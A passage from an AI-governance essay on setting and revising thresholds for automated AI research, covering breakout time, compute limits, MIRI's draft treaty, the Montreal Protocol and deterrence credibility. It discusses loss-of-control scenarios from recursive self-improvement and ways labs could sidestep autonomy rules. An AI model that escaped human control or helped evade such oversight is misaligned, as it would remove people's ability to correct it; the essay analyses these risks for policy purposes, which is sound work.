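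The argument for measuring in time is that AI progress speeds itself up, whereas the second half of a bomb's worth of uranium takes as much work to enrich as the first. An AI that is 80% of the way to the dangerous level helps its makers cover the last fifth faster than the one before, so a model that is harmless in itself may still be too close to that level. The two to three years include a large allowance for error. If the true time is a third of the estimate, states that aimed for three years still have a year to respond, while states that aimed for one year have four months.

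States could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted level of AI or by limiting how many chips anyone may hold. They could also lower the permitted level later. If someone leaked a method for much more efficient training, for instance, the authority in charge might order developers to delete their strongest permitted models and go back to the previous ones.

This is a better way to express the margin than a fixed score because it uses the same units as the reaction lag. It still requires an estimate of speed, and an error in that estimate matters a great deal. Suppose states permit AI that is 24 months of research at the ordinary pace short of danger. A rogue project working at twice that pace would reach danger in a year, and one working at five times that pace would take less than five months. The AI Futures Project's November revision shows how far such estimates can move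 within a few months.

The margin may also be gone already. If the group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, a margin of two to three years would have had to start in 2024 or 2025. The September proposal accepted this, at least in part. It estimated that full self-improvement was only one or two years off at current speed and called for developers to destroy their strongest models, including GPT-6. Rolling back much further would achieve little, because models that anyone can download were only six to eight months behind.

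The margin shrinks over time, however large it is at the start. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At first the rival would need twelve months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, which has stopped producing anything new to copy. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so by month 24 catching up in secret would take only 5.7 months. Under Gan's assumed payoffs, the two countries can deter cheating only while the catch-up time is longer than about 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months. Those payoffs are invented, so the exact month means little. The mechanism looks sound, though, and a threshold with a comfortable margin in its first year could have too little in its third even if nobody cheats.

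A longer margin also means losing more of AI's benefits. Gan's paper on risk ceilings gives a rough estimate of how much. In one policy, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path with a delay. The version that loses the least value while keeping the monthly risk under Gan's ceiling spends seven and a half months on safety first. Customers lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but around half of it over the first two. Under a more cautious version, which allows for safety research being less productive than hoped, they lose 13% over five years and everything over the first two. These delays are at most a year, so a breakout time of two or three years would presumably lead to much larger losses. The two-year losses would matter more than the five-year ones to a government facing an election within two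 years.

### Nobody knows the numbers

All of this needs values for *p*, *q* and *M*. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. In October 2026 Conitzer, a game theorist and AI researcher, joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement.

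The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from modest ones, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to demanding ones, such as deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers differed so much because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

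The process might fizzle out, in which case there would be nothing to miss. If it takes off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's AI that could hack systems and prove theorems but would mostly stay inside computers. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and building robots, while still reasoning in ways people can follow. Or it might understand the world in terms that people can't grasp, so they would see things change without knowing why. At the first level, *M* is something like a very bad wave of cyberattacks, and a government could reasonably refuse to risk a war over it. At the third level, it is hard to say what *M* measures. Conitzer doubts that anyone has thought much about which level to expect.

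A small game in the same paper shows how much depends on this. Two players each decide whether to start a recursion. Starting one gives that player a benefit of 1, and each recursion does expected damage *r* to both players. If *r* is below 1/2, both do better if both start than if neither does. Between 1/2 and 1, each has a reason to start although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1, starting is a mistake even for a player with no rival. A state that threatens sabotage in the first case is threatening to destroy something valuable, and in the last case it mainly needs to convince its rival that the damage is that high. Threats fit the middle case best, but nobody can show that *r* falls in that range.

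The decision rule can still show what a position assumes. An official who puts the chance of danger at 20%, and the chance that the loop runs during a delay at 50%, but still wants to wait, is treating a missed recursion as less than eight times as bad as a false alarm. That gives other people a specific claim to dispute, rather than a feeling that the time isn't right.

Waiting won't fill all the gaps equally, though. With another year of measurements like METR's, a government would know more about how close a recursion is, and perhaps how fast it would go. It would learn little about how bad the result would be, because that evidence would come only with the result itself. The OECD handbook warns that delay gains nothing when further information can't resolve the ignorance. It also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary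 values right. Two governments with identical intelligence reports could set their thresholds years apart because one has in mind a wave of hacking and the other the loss of human control.

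## How can a threshold be made provisional or revisable?

A government that cannot settle these numbers can still adopt a provisional threshold if it decides in advance how to change it. It needs rules on who may change the threshold, what evidence they need, whether they may loosen it as well as tighten it, and how long a change takes. It also needs a rule, which drafters easily neglect, on which version applies while the parties disagree. If the old limit stands until everyone agrees to replace it, any party can keep it in place by refusing to agree, whereas if it expires unless everyone renews it, any party can end it by refusing.

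### Why limits on computing power go out of date

The best-known legal thresholds for AI are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the developer must then do extra testing and report incidents to them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at 10^26.

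In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team use the same measure in a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a measure that a developer can estimate in advance, the number of operations.

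Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years after states adopted a limit of 10^24 operations, a developer who obeyed it could build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations at the start. To hold ability constant, the states would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 by then. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of average progress.

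Developers have also been spending more on training, which creates the opposite problem. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty. A regulator who wants to supervise only the few leading developers would have to keep raising the threshold, while one who wants to block a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering it. The parties therefore need to agree on which purpose the threshold serves before they debate the right level.

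### Who can change the European and Californian limits?

The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block but not rewrite. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission must use this power when necessary to keep up with advances in the technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. When the duties for these models took effect in August 2025, the figure was still the one negotiators had agreed in December 2023.

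The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter class, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. This lets officials correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold. A similar arrangement would be harder to use in a threat between rival states, because a state that reserves the right to treat projects below its red line as if they were above it has no clear red line.

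California's clause is weaker. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Unless lawmakers treat a bill as urgent, one they pass in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so a flaw the department finds in its first review would last at least another year.

### The ozone treaty's fast track

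States have more experience of revising limits among themselves under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, describes a fast procedure called an adjustment, which changes the amounts or dates for chemicals the treaty already covers. The parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of the other parties. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

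The parties have used this procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, and more followed. Getting from the vote to a binding rule has taken seven to ten months:

- *London:* the parties adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, by the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).
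- *Copenhagen:* the changes of November 1992 took ten months, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.
- *Vienna:* the changes of December 1995 took just under eight, as the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows.
- *Quito:* the changes of November 2018 took a little over seven, by the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

Including the six months' notice, a change under the Montreal Protocol takes 13 to 16 months from formal proposal to binding rule, which is quick for a treaty. Adding a new group of chemicals instead requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment, agreed in October 2016, came into force in January 2019, more than 26 months later. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) published the amendment's text as *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

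Adjustments can tighten or loosen the controls. In 2007 the parties used one to speed up the phase-out of a group of refrigerants, as UNEP's *Annex III* (2007) records. The Quito changes added exemptions to the same phase-out for servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, solvents used in making rocket engines, and sprays that treat burns. Any country may adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires without asking the others.

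Two features of this procedure would be hard to reproduce for AI. The first is that the parties base their adjustments on regular expert assessments of the science. Similar assessments of automated AI research would need evidence that belongs to a handful of companies, whereas the ozone layer has no owner who can withhold the data. The second feature, the vote, is a bigger obstacle. In a treaty with nearly 200 members, a two-thirds majority can overrule a country that objects, but a change to an agreement between the United States and China would need the consent of both.

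### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft in November 2025 and has since revised it. Under the revised text, nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations or add more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing one. Runs above 10^22 need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit for new models. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

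An Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to learn what a given amount of computing now achieves. It would then propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto a change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. All the parties would review the whole agreement every three years, though Scher and colleagues think that interval may prove too long.

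The need for consensus is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it makes a lax limit just as hard to tighten. Suppose that a new algorithm makes 10^24 operations dangerous and the technical body uses its emergency power to cut the limit to 10^23. If either China or the United States suspects a trick by the other and withholds its consent, the limit goes back to 10^24 on the thirty-first day. The two governments therefore have only a month to agree to keep the lower limit.

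The draft would also require a state that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After it left, the remaining members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A government would need to be very worried about AI to sign this, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

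They warn that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. If the number of operations needed for training kept falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, could produce what takes 10^24 now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. They argue that without this ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

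AI that can automate AI research would weaken the agreement in a different way. A company that already had such a model could use thousands of copies to find better algorithms without a large training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive than controlling training. Their inspectors would check that the chips in monitored facilities were not doing banned research, but an AI agent looking for a better training method may look much like one writing ordinary software. The plan works best if states stop before anyone has such a model. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so little time remains to do that, and the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 may be the least urgent part of the draft to revise.

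### When should states loosen a limit?

Most proposals concentrate on imposing limits and are vague about how those limits would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how states might agree to relax a limit on training operations once it had served its purpose. None of the arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed contains criteria for ending the agreement because the danger has passed. They mostly have time limits, review meetings and rights of withdrawal.

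Finke graded conditions on how accurately they track the real risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them. No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Anybody can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Evidence of progress in safety research tracks the risk best but is harder to agree on. People would also try to manipulate the conditions. AI companies would try to satisfy the letter of a condition, and if the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause one.

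Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to studying the ozone layer and left binding cuts for later, which they agreed on in Montreal in 1987. Because AI moves so much faster, Finke reverses the order by starting with the restrictions and then working out the rules for relaxing them.

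I would not call this a safe default. The extension needs agreement, so a state that wants the limit to end after year five can reject every proposed condition. Developers who expected that would also spend the fifth year preparing, as Finke notes. The nuclear treaty New START had a similar deadline. The United States and Russia extended it for five years only days before it was due to lapse, Russia announced during those five years that it was suspending its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

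States could leave Finke's agreement with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The figure comes from the fastest construction of a large AI datacentre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The notice period is therefore based on a guess about construction speed, and would need revising if construction sped up. It is also designed mainly for a rival building a new datacentre. Four months might be far too long if the emergency were a feedback loop running on chips that a rival already had.

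### If-then commitments

A threshold can also be provisional because its makers openly call it a guess. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples of what *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls if-then commitments. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire and proposes six, including the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

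He argues for setting tripwires early, on the basis of "educated guesses", and refining them as people learn more. Thorough research could take years, and AI companies are not waiting for it before they build stronger models. He thinks a tripwire is worth having only if the danger is plausible and severe, the ability might arrive fairly soon, and the safeguards take a lot of preparation. He looked for dangers with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Because the safeguards take so much preparation, companies have to commit to them before the evidence is in. If a safeguard is cheap and quick, a company can adopt it when the danger looks plausible.

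Karnofsky also suggests deciding in advance what the hardest test for each tripwire would be, which he calls a limit evaluation. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can use easier tests as long as their models fail them, because a model that fails an easy test would presumably fail the hard one. Once models pass the easier tests, the developer moves on to the hard one without having to agree on a new test. This would have helped with Anthropic's tests of automated research, on which its models now score near the maximum. For AI research, though, the hardest test would probably be a whole research project without human help, which could take weeks or months to run.

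Companies have revised these commitments faster than governments could. Anthropic cleared up the ambiguity in its February 2026 threshold within five weeks. It could do that because it needed nobody else's consent, which is also why outsiders worry that it could move the threshold whenever keeping it became inconvenient. A state that threatens its rivals without a treaty can likewise change its red line overnight without their consent, but they may then stop believing the threat.

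### Can any revision keep up with a fast loop?

The main objection to provisional thresholds is that a yearly review cannot keep up with a feedback loop that runs in months. On the central figures from Chan and colleagues, the pace of research would not yet have doubled at a review held nine months after full automation. It would reach tenfold in month 17, four months before the next review.

| Way of changing the limit | Calendar time | Progress meanwhile, at twice the ordinary pace | Progress meanwhile, at ten times | If the parties disagree |
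|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency order | One week (assumed) | 0.5 months | 2 months | Old limit returns after 30 days |
| EU AI Act, time for objections only | 3–6 months | 6–12 months | 30–60 months | Old limit stands |
| Yearly review | Up to 12 months | Up to 24 months | Up to 120 months | Usually, old limit stands |
| Montreal adjustment, from proposal | 13–16 months | 26–32 months | 130–160 months | Two-thirds can decide |
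| MIRI draft, three-yearly review | Up to 36 months | Up to 72 months | Up to 360 months | Old limit stands |

*Progress in ordinary-pace months.*

The larger figures in the tenfold column show that scheduled reviews and treaty votes are too slow to be useful once a fast loop of automated AI research is under way. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody expects research to continue at that pace for three years with nothing else changing. At twice the ordinary pace, which is about METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026, a yearly review is poor but not useless.

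**Scheduled review.** States could schedule reviews by progress instead of by date, holding one after each year's worth of progress at the ordinary pace. Reviews would then come every six months at twice that pace and every five weeks at ten times. But somebody has to measure the pace first, and METR needed eleven weeks to do that at a cooperating company. Once progress reached nearly five times the ordinary pace, each review would be due before its measurements were ready. The idea is still worth adopting, because it would make reviews more frequent during the early acceleration, when they can still do some good.

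An expiry date forces the parties to review a threshold, and it may persuade a hesitant government to accept one, since a mistake would not be permanent. It does not protect against a fast feedback loop. If no limit replaces the expired one, an expiry date that falls during an acceleration is the worst case in this comparison. States could instead agree that a stricter limit takes effect on expiry, which would give everyone who dislikes the stricter limit a reason to negotiate a replacement in time. I suspect few governments would agree to this, because it would give the party that prefers the stricter limit a reason to stall.

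States can set two thresholds, an early one that triggers inspection and a later one that triggers action. They can then gather evidence and argue over it while research is still fairly slow. MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring from 10^22 operations and imposes a ban from 10^24. A large cluster can cross that hundredfold gap quickly. If 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22, then 10,000 of them take about 17 minutes, and they pass 10^24 after 28 hours. The lower threshold gives a useful warning only because developers must report a run before starting it and inspectors are already on site. It gives no warning about a hidden cluster, and inspectors might fail to find one with roughly 10,000 chips.

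A threshold for automated research could have two lines. The lower one might be the point where AI leads half of a company's research, and the upper one full autonomy. If AI's share rises as fast as the share of research Claude leads at Anthropic has been rising, the gap between the lines might last only months. Negotiations about inspections could easily take longer than that if they began when the lower line was crossed. States would therefore have to agree on the inspectors' access beforehand and have it take effect at the crossing. The upper line would still need a margin of breakout time after it.

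A feedback loop creates an urgent need only for stricter limits, so states could let a few officials tighten a limit immediately and require everyone's agreement to loosen it. Of the designs here, this one answers the objection best. MIRI's draft includes a similar emergency power, but the old limit returns after 30 days if either country objects. That is probably too short, because inspectors would have to produce evidence that satisfied both governments in well under half the time METR took at Anthropic. If the stricter limit lasted six months, the inspectors would have time to finish, and the two governments could still agree to end it sooner.

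The power to lower the limit by emergency order invites abuse, because a state could declare an emergency to cripple its rival's best project. The lowered limit should therefore apply to every party, including the one that asked for it. This is only a partial safeguard, since a country that is behind gives up less when everyone stops. States could also cap how far a single order may lower the limit, for instance to a tenth of its previous level, and bar a second order based on the same evidence. Orders should also expire, because otherwise false alarms would accumulate and the limit would only get stricter.

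Even an order that takes effect within a week does nothing until somebody notices the acceleration, which will take months if a rival is hiding its work. States can use reviews to correct errors whose effects build slowly, such as a wrong estimate of how fast algorithms improve or a badly worded definition. But they would have to set the threshold roughly right before a feedback loop started, and keep the emergency power in reserve.

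## Does a threshold that can move still deter?

A state that revises its threshold as it learns may make it more accurate but fail to deter anyone. A rival holds back only if it believes the threat, and it has more reason to believe a threat that would be hard to withdraw. A state that has reserved the right to move its threshold can easily back out of its threat. The rival can then press for a new threshold, or advance in steps too small to be worth punishing and wait for the state to raise it.

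### Commitment and small steps

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling argued that backing down from a commitment has to be hard. "If commitments could be undone by declaration they would be worthless," he wrote. Governments stake their honour and reputation on a commitment so that they cannot drop it at short notice. A government that abandons one anyway makes its other commitments less believable.

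He also described how to get round a commitment without challenging it. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. No single step is worth a fight, and soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight. MIRI feared this kind of salami slicing in AI research, and said MAIM's major problem was the lack of a clear line that outsiders could monitor.

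*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand by small unilateral moves, gives five conditions that favour the method: retaliating would harm the state that does it, the gain is hard to reverse, each step takes few resources, the other side does not fear much more to come, and further gains are possible. Automated AI research meets at least four of them. Attacking a datacentre risks war. Sabotage can destroy chips but not what researchers have learned. Each step tends to pay for itself, because companies automate to get more done, and each step makes the next one easier. The exception is the fourth condition, since anyone worried about a feedback loop already expects more. But a government can truthfully call each advance the commercial decision of a private firm, which makes it harder for other states to object.

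The best data on vague lines concern territory. Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) collected every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. States also seized land far more often than they obtained it by threats, by about nine to one since the First World War according to *Salami Tactics*, which draws on Altman's later work.

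This is good evidence that gaps in a line invite challenges, but it covers only the land grabs that happened, so it doesn't show how many vague borders went untested. It also describes a different weakness from the one Schelling worried about, because in Altman's account a state can fully believe a threat and still find a way round it. A fixed line with vague wording always has that weakness, whereas a precise line that changes every year may have no grey area on any given day.

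### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line fixed in advance. They define deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, and they want states to do this with precise lines, strategic ambiguity (deliberately leaving a rival unsure what would provoke a response) and continuing dialogue.

Hendrycks and Khoja give two examples of useful vagueness. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also require "reasonable" conduct without defining it, and people still obey them. Hendrycks and Khoja call tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, particularly fragile.

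They think a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) would give a rival too little information. But they think states can start with an ambiguous line and sharpen it by discussing how they would respond to particular developments. If the discussions fail, a state can use early, mild sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far. On this view, moving a threshold is a normal part of communicating.

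Schelling partly supports the view that a threshold that can move still deters. In *The strategy of conflict* he rejected the idea that a trip wire either works or doesn't, because a rival weighs a range of probabilities. He also thought uncertainty could discourage small encroachments, since rivals are less tempted to exploit loopholes when a state sometimes reacts to violations it could have ignored.

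In the cyberattack example, though, the lack of attacks is poor evidence that the threat works. A blackout is sudden and obvious, and a foreign government would gain little by causing one outside a war. Rivals have done a lot below the unstated limit. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to networks in the energy, water and transport sectors, which could be preparation for the kind of attack the generals want to prevent. Automated AI research is more like those intrusions than like a blackout, since it advances gradually and mostly out of sight.

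The word "reasonable" works in law because a judge decides what it means in each case, the parties have to accept the ruling, and past rulings guide everyone else. The United States and China have no such judge, so each would decide for itself whether the other's research was "fully autonomous". Regular talks could create something like case law, but only if both governments disclosed what their laboratories were doing.

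The tax law argument is stronger because a precise rule shows people what to get around. A laboratory could keep its research from counting as "fully autonomous" by paying one employee to approve plans without reading them. A looser standard, such as "no meaningful human control", would cover this. Vague wording may therefore help against a rival that exploits the rule, but it doesn't help a state find out what the rival is doing.

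Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because it also advanced gradually. In 2021 the American envoy Robert Malley warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if the programme got "too close for comfort" (Brewer and Miller, *A Redline for Iran?*). Three years later, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) described a programme that had "crept closer and closer toward breakout". Noronha wanted a firmer line, but he cited the US government's own intelligence that Iran had put itself in a better position to build a bomb. The United States did act on its warning, bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but the warning had not stopped the programme from advancing. Vagueness was not the only reason, since in 2018 the United States had left the deal that limited the programme.

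Russia's warnings over Ukraine had more effect. Western governments gradually crossed Russia's vague lines by sending heavier weapons, and many observers concluded that Russia was bluffing. Defense Priorities' *The claim that Russia doesn’t possess any solid red lines* (2024) disputes that conclusion. According to *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, Russia's nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid, and flexible ground rules for avoiding escalation developed piecemeal during the war. Russia's vague lines therefore slowed Western aid even though Western governments kept crossing them. A similar delay would help against a fast feedback loop, but a state that fears superintelligence wants more than a delay.

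Using sabotage to communicate a line is the riskiest part of Hendrycks and Khoja's answer. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) see some indication that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, because often neither side yet understands the other's red lines. Sabotage intended as a message would come at that stage. The rival might also misread it, taking well-hidden sabotage for a software fault or poorly hidden sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

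### Rivals who have not heard about the line

Dialogue depends on the researchers knowing that a threshold exists. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they will know. They argue that MAIM works only if the key people on each side already believe that pushing ahead brings a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. They borrow a warning from nuclear crises that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Schelling similarly allowed for an East German official who stops a convoy because nobody has told him the rules.

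The problem is worse when companies do the research. Diplomats read foreign governments' announcements, but an engineering manager who decides to let AI agents run without review may never have heard of the threshold, and each revision has to reach that manager too. Anthropic rewrote the relevant part of its own policy five times in less than three years. If a state revised its threshold that often, some laboratory in the rival country would probably be working to an old version. But a state can't simply keep the threshold fixed, because better algorithms and chips make AI, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's phrase, "a moving target".

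Companies that don't know about a line can also weaken the threat behind it. Suppose a rival government thinks a vague threat is equally likely to be real or a bluff. If it is real, each small advance has a 20% chance of provoking a response, so the first advance carries a 10% risk. If a response would harm the rival 20 times as much as an advance would benefit it, the government should hold back whenever the risk is above 5%, as it is here.

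Now suppose the country's companies take five steps anyway, unaware of the threat, and nothing happens. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if the threat is real, and 100% if it is a bluff. The government should now put the chance that the threat is real at 0.33/(0.33 + 1), or about 25%, and the risk of the next step at just under 5%, so it has a reason to allow what it would have forbidden at the start. But treating the threat as a bluff could still be a serious mistake, because there is a one in four chance that it is real.

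To prevent this, the threatening state would have to respond to some of the small steps. Mild sabotage suits that purpose. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, people playing the United States and China often use it in secret against each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly. The sample is small, but it suggests that a state can keep a vague threat believable without being able to stop its rival.

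### Which revisions weaken a threat?

Some critics object to moving a red line at all. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warned that the "constant shifting" of lines drawn by the United States, Israel and others damages the credibility of those who set them. Gould-Davies, writing about Russia, thinks that a state's red lines are almost never fixed. If he is right, rivals already expect some movement, and the damage to credibility depends on how and when a line moves.

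Schelling pointed out that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. A state that loosens its threshold gives rivals reason to doubt its threat. If it tightens the threshold instead, they have reason to doubt that staying below it will keep them safe.

Suppose a state announces in January that it will sabotage any project in which AI leads more than half of the research. In June its spies report that a rival's project has reached 55%. The state's experts find that people still choose the research problems and conclude that the threshold was too low, so in July the state raises it to 75%.

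The experts may be right, but a state that had been bluffing would also redraw the line and give the same explanation. Suppose the rival thinks a determined state would redraw the line 30% of the time, because the line was wrong, and a bluffing state would do so 90% of the time. If the rival began with even odds, it should now put the chance that the state is determined at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. It will expect the 75% line to move too, and it has learned that crossing a line can get it moved.

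Now suppose instead that the state had published a rule in January setting the limit at 50%. On 1 July the limit will rise to 75% if outside evaluators find that people still choose the problems at the leading laboratories, and fall to 40% if they find otherwise. The rival stays at 48%, the evaluators find that people do, and the limit rises. A determined state and a bluffing one would both have followed the rule, so the rival learns nothing about the state's resolve and should keep its estimate at even odds. The rival has also gained by staying below the limit until the review.

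Even with the rule, the state would have had to respond or lose credibility if the rival had reached 55% in June. The rule also gives the rival a reason to mislead the evaluators and a date to plan around. If the rule turns out to be badly designed, the state has to use its discretion to change it, which brings back the first problem.

| Who changes the line, and how | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
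| One state, by discretion | Looks like backing down if a rival has crossed, but costs little if nobody is close | The threat stays believable, but a rival that complied may doubt that complying keeps it safe |
| One state, by a published rule | Reveals little about resolve if the rival can check the inputs | The rival can prepare, though anyone above the new line still has to retreat |
| Both states, by agreement | Neither state has to look weak, unless one had already crossed | Each has accepted the limit for itself |

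Revising a threshold by agreement with a rival is the safest way to preserve credibility, because a rival that signs the revision gives up the chance to make it look like a retreat. Schelling noted that an opponent can make it easier or harder for a state to drop a commitment. From 1958, for example, China kept up military pressure on Quemoy, an island held by the government in Taiwan, which made any American withdrawal of support look like a retreat under duress. However, a rival can refuse to sign a revision.

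A state that has to loosen its line after a crossing can at least ask for something in return. In 2012 President Obama called Syrian use of chemical weapons a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to strike but did not, and Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, but the bargain still achieved more than redrawing the line alone would have. The state in the example could have offered to accept 75% in exchange for inspectors in the rival's laboratories.

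Tightening the threshold is fairly safe while the rival is still well below the new line. If the rival is already above it, the threat shifts from deterrence to what Schelling called compellence. Deterrence tells a rival not to start something, while compellence tells it to act, for example by going back. A demand to go back raises the question of how far, and the threatening state has to make the first move. If China announced tomorrow that it would sabotage any company where AI leads more than 20% of the research, it would be demanding that Anthropic undo changes the company has already made, since Claude led 26% of its research in August.

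Such a demand also needs a deadline. Schelling observed that too little time makes compliance impossible and too much makes it unnecessary. Three months might be a fair period for reorganising a laboratory, but a laboratory working at ten times the ordinary pace would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The emergency orders that let officials tighten a limit quickly would have this problem, so they work best well before anyone reaches the new limit.

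A rival can also have crossed a line before it is announced. The Trump administration drew what an article in War on the Rocks called a "constantly shifting (and imprecise) red line" over North Korea's nuclear weapons. By 2015, senior defence officials had already said publicly, at least four times, that North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a missile able to reach American territory, but the Obama White House had played those assessments down. A government that cannot agree internally on whether a rival has crossed a line will struggle to persuade the rival that crossing it matters. Even METR and Anthropic were unsure for months whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

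States can reduce these problems by being precise about what they forbid and vague about how they will respond, much as the United States is over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja's cyberattack example does the reverse, attaching a specific response to a vague line. Clear wording leaves fewer grey areas and lets rivals see what a revision changed. A vague response lets the state avoid promising an attack it might not want to make, so a mistaken line does less harm. This approach can still fail. As Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers wrote in *When Redlines Fail* (2022) that an adversary can ignore a redline, though they did not think states should abandon redlines altogether.

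### An early warning from Europe

The 2026 proposal *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* recommends that France, Britain and the EU act soon to communicate "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds in advance. Its long-term aim is an international organisation with a few secure facilities that would hold most of the computing power used for leading AI.

One trigger would be AI automating a substantial part of AI research outside such a cooperative arrangement. Others are vaguer, such as a leading state revealing too little about how it uses its computing power. The response would start with trade restrictions and escalate much as MAIM's does, with missile strikes on datacentres as a last resort.

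The proposal favours ambiguity because a government that has promised an automatic response may feel forced to escalate to protect its credibility. The argument for announcing thresholds early is that threatened states will eventually announce them anyway. If they wait, the public and officials will have little time to understand the danger, and governments little time to cooperate, before somebody crosses one. A "justifiable" intervention is one that outsiders could recognise as a response to a real danger. European states would therefore first try to build agreement that automating AI research outside a common project threatens everyone. They would address the warning to all countries, which the author expects to seem less aggressive than a threat from Washington or Beijing against the other.

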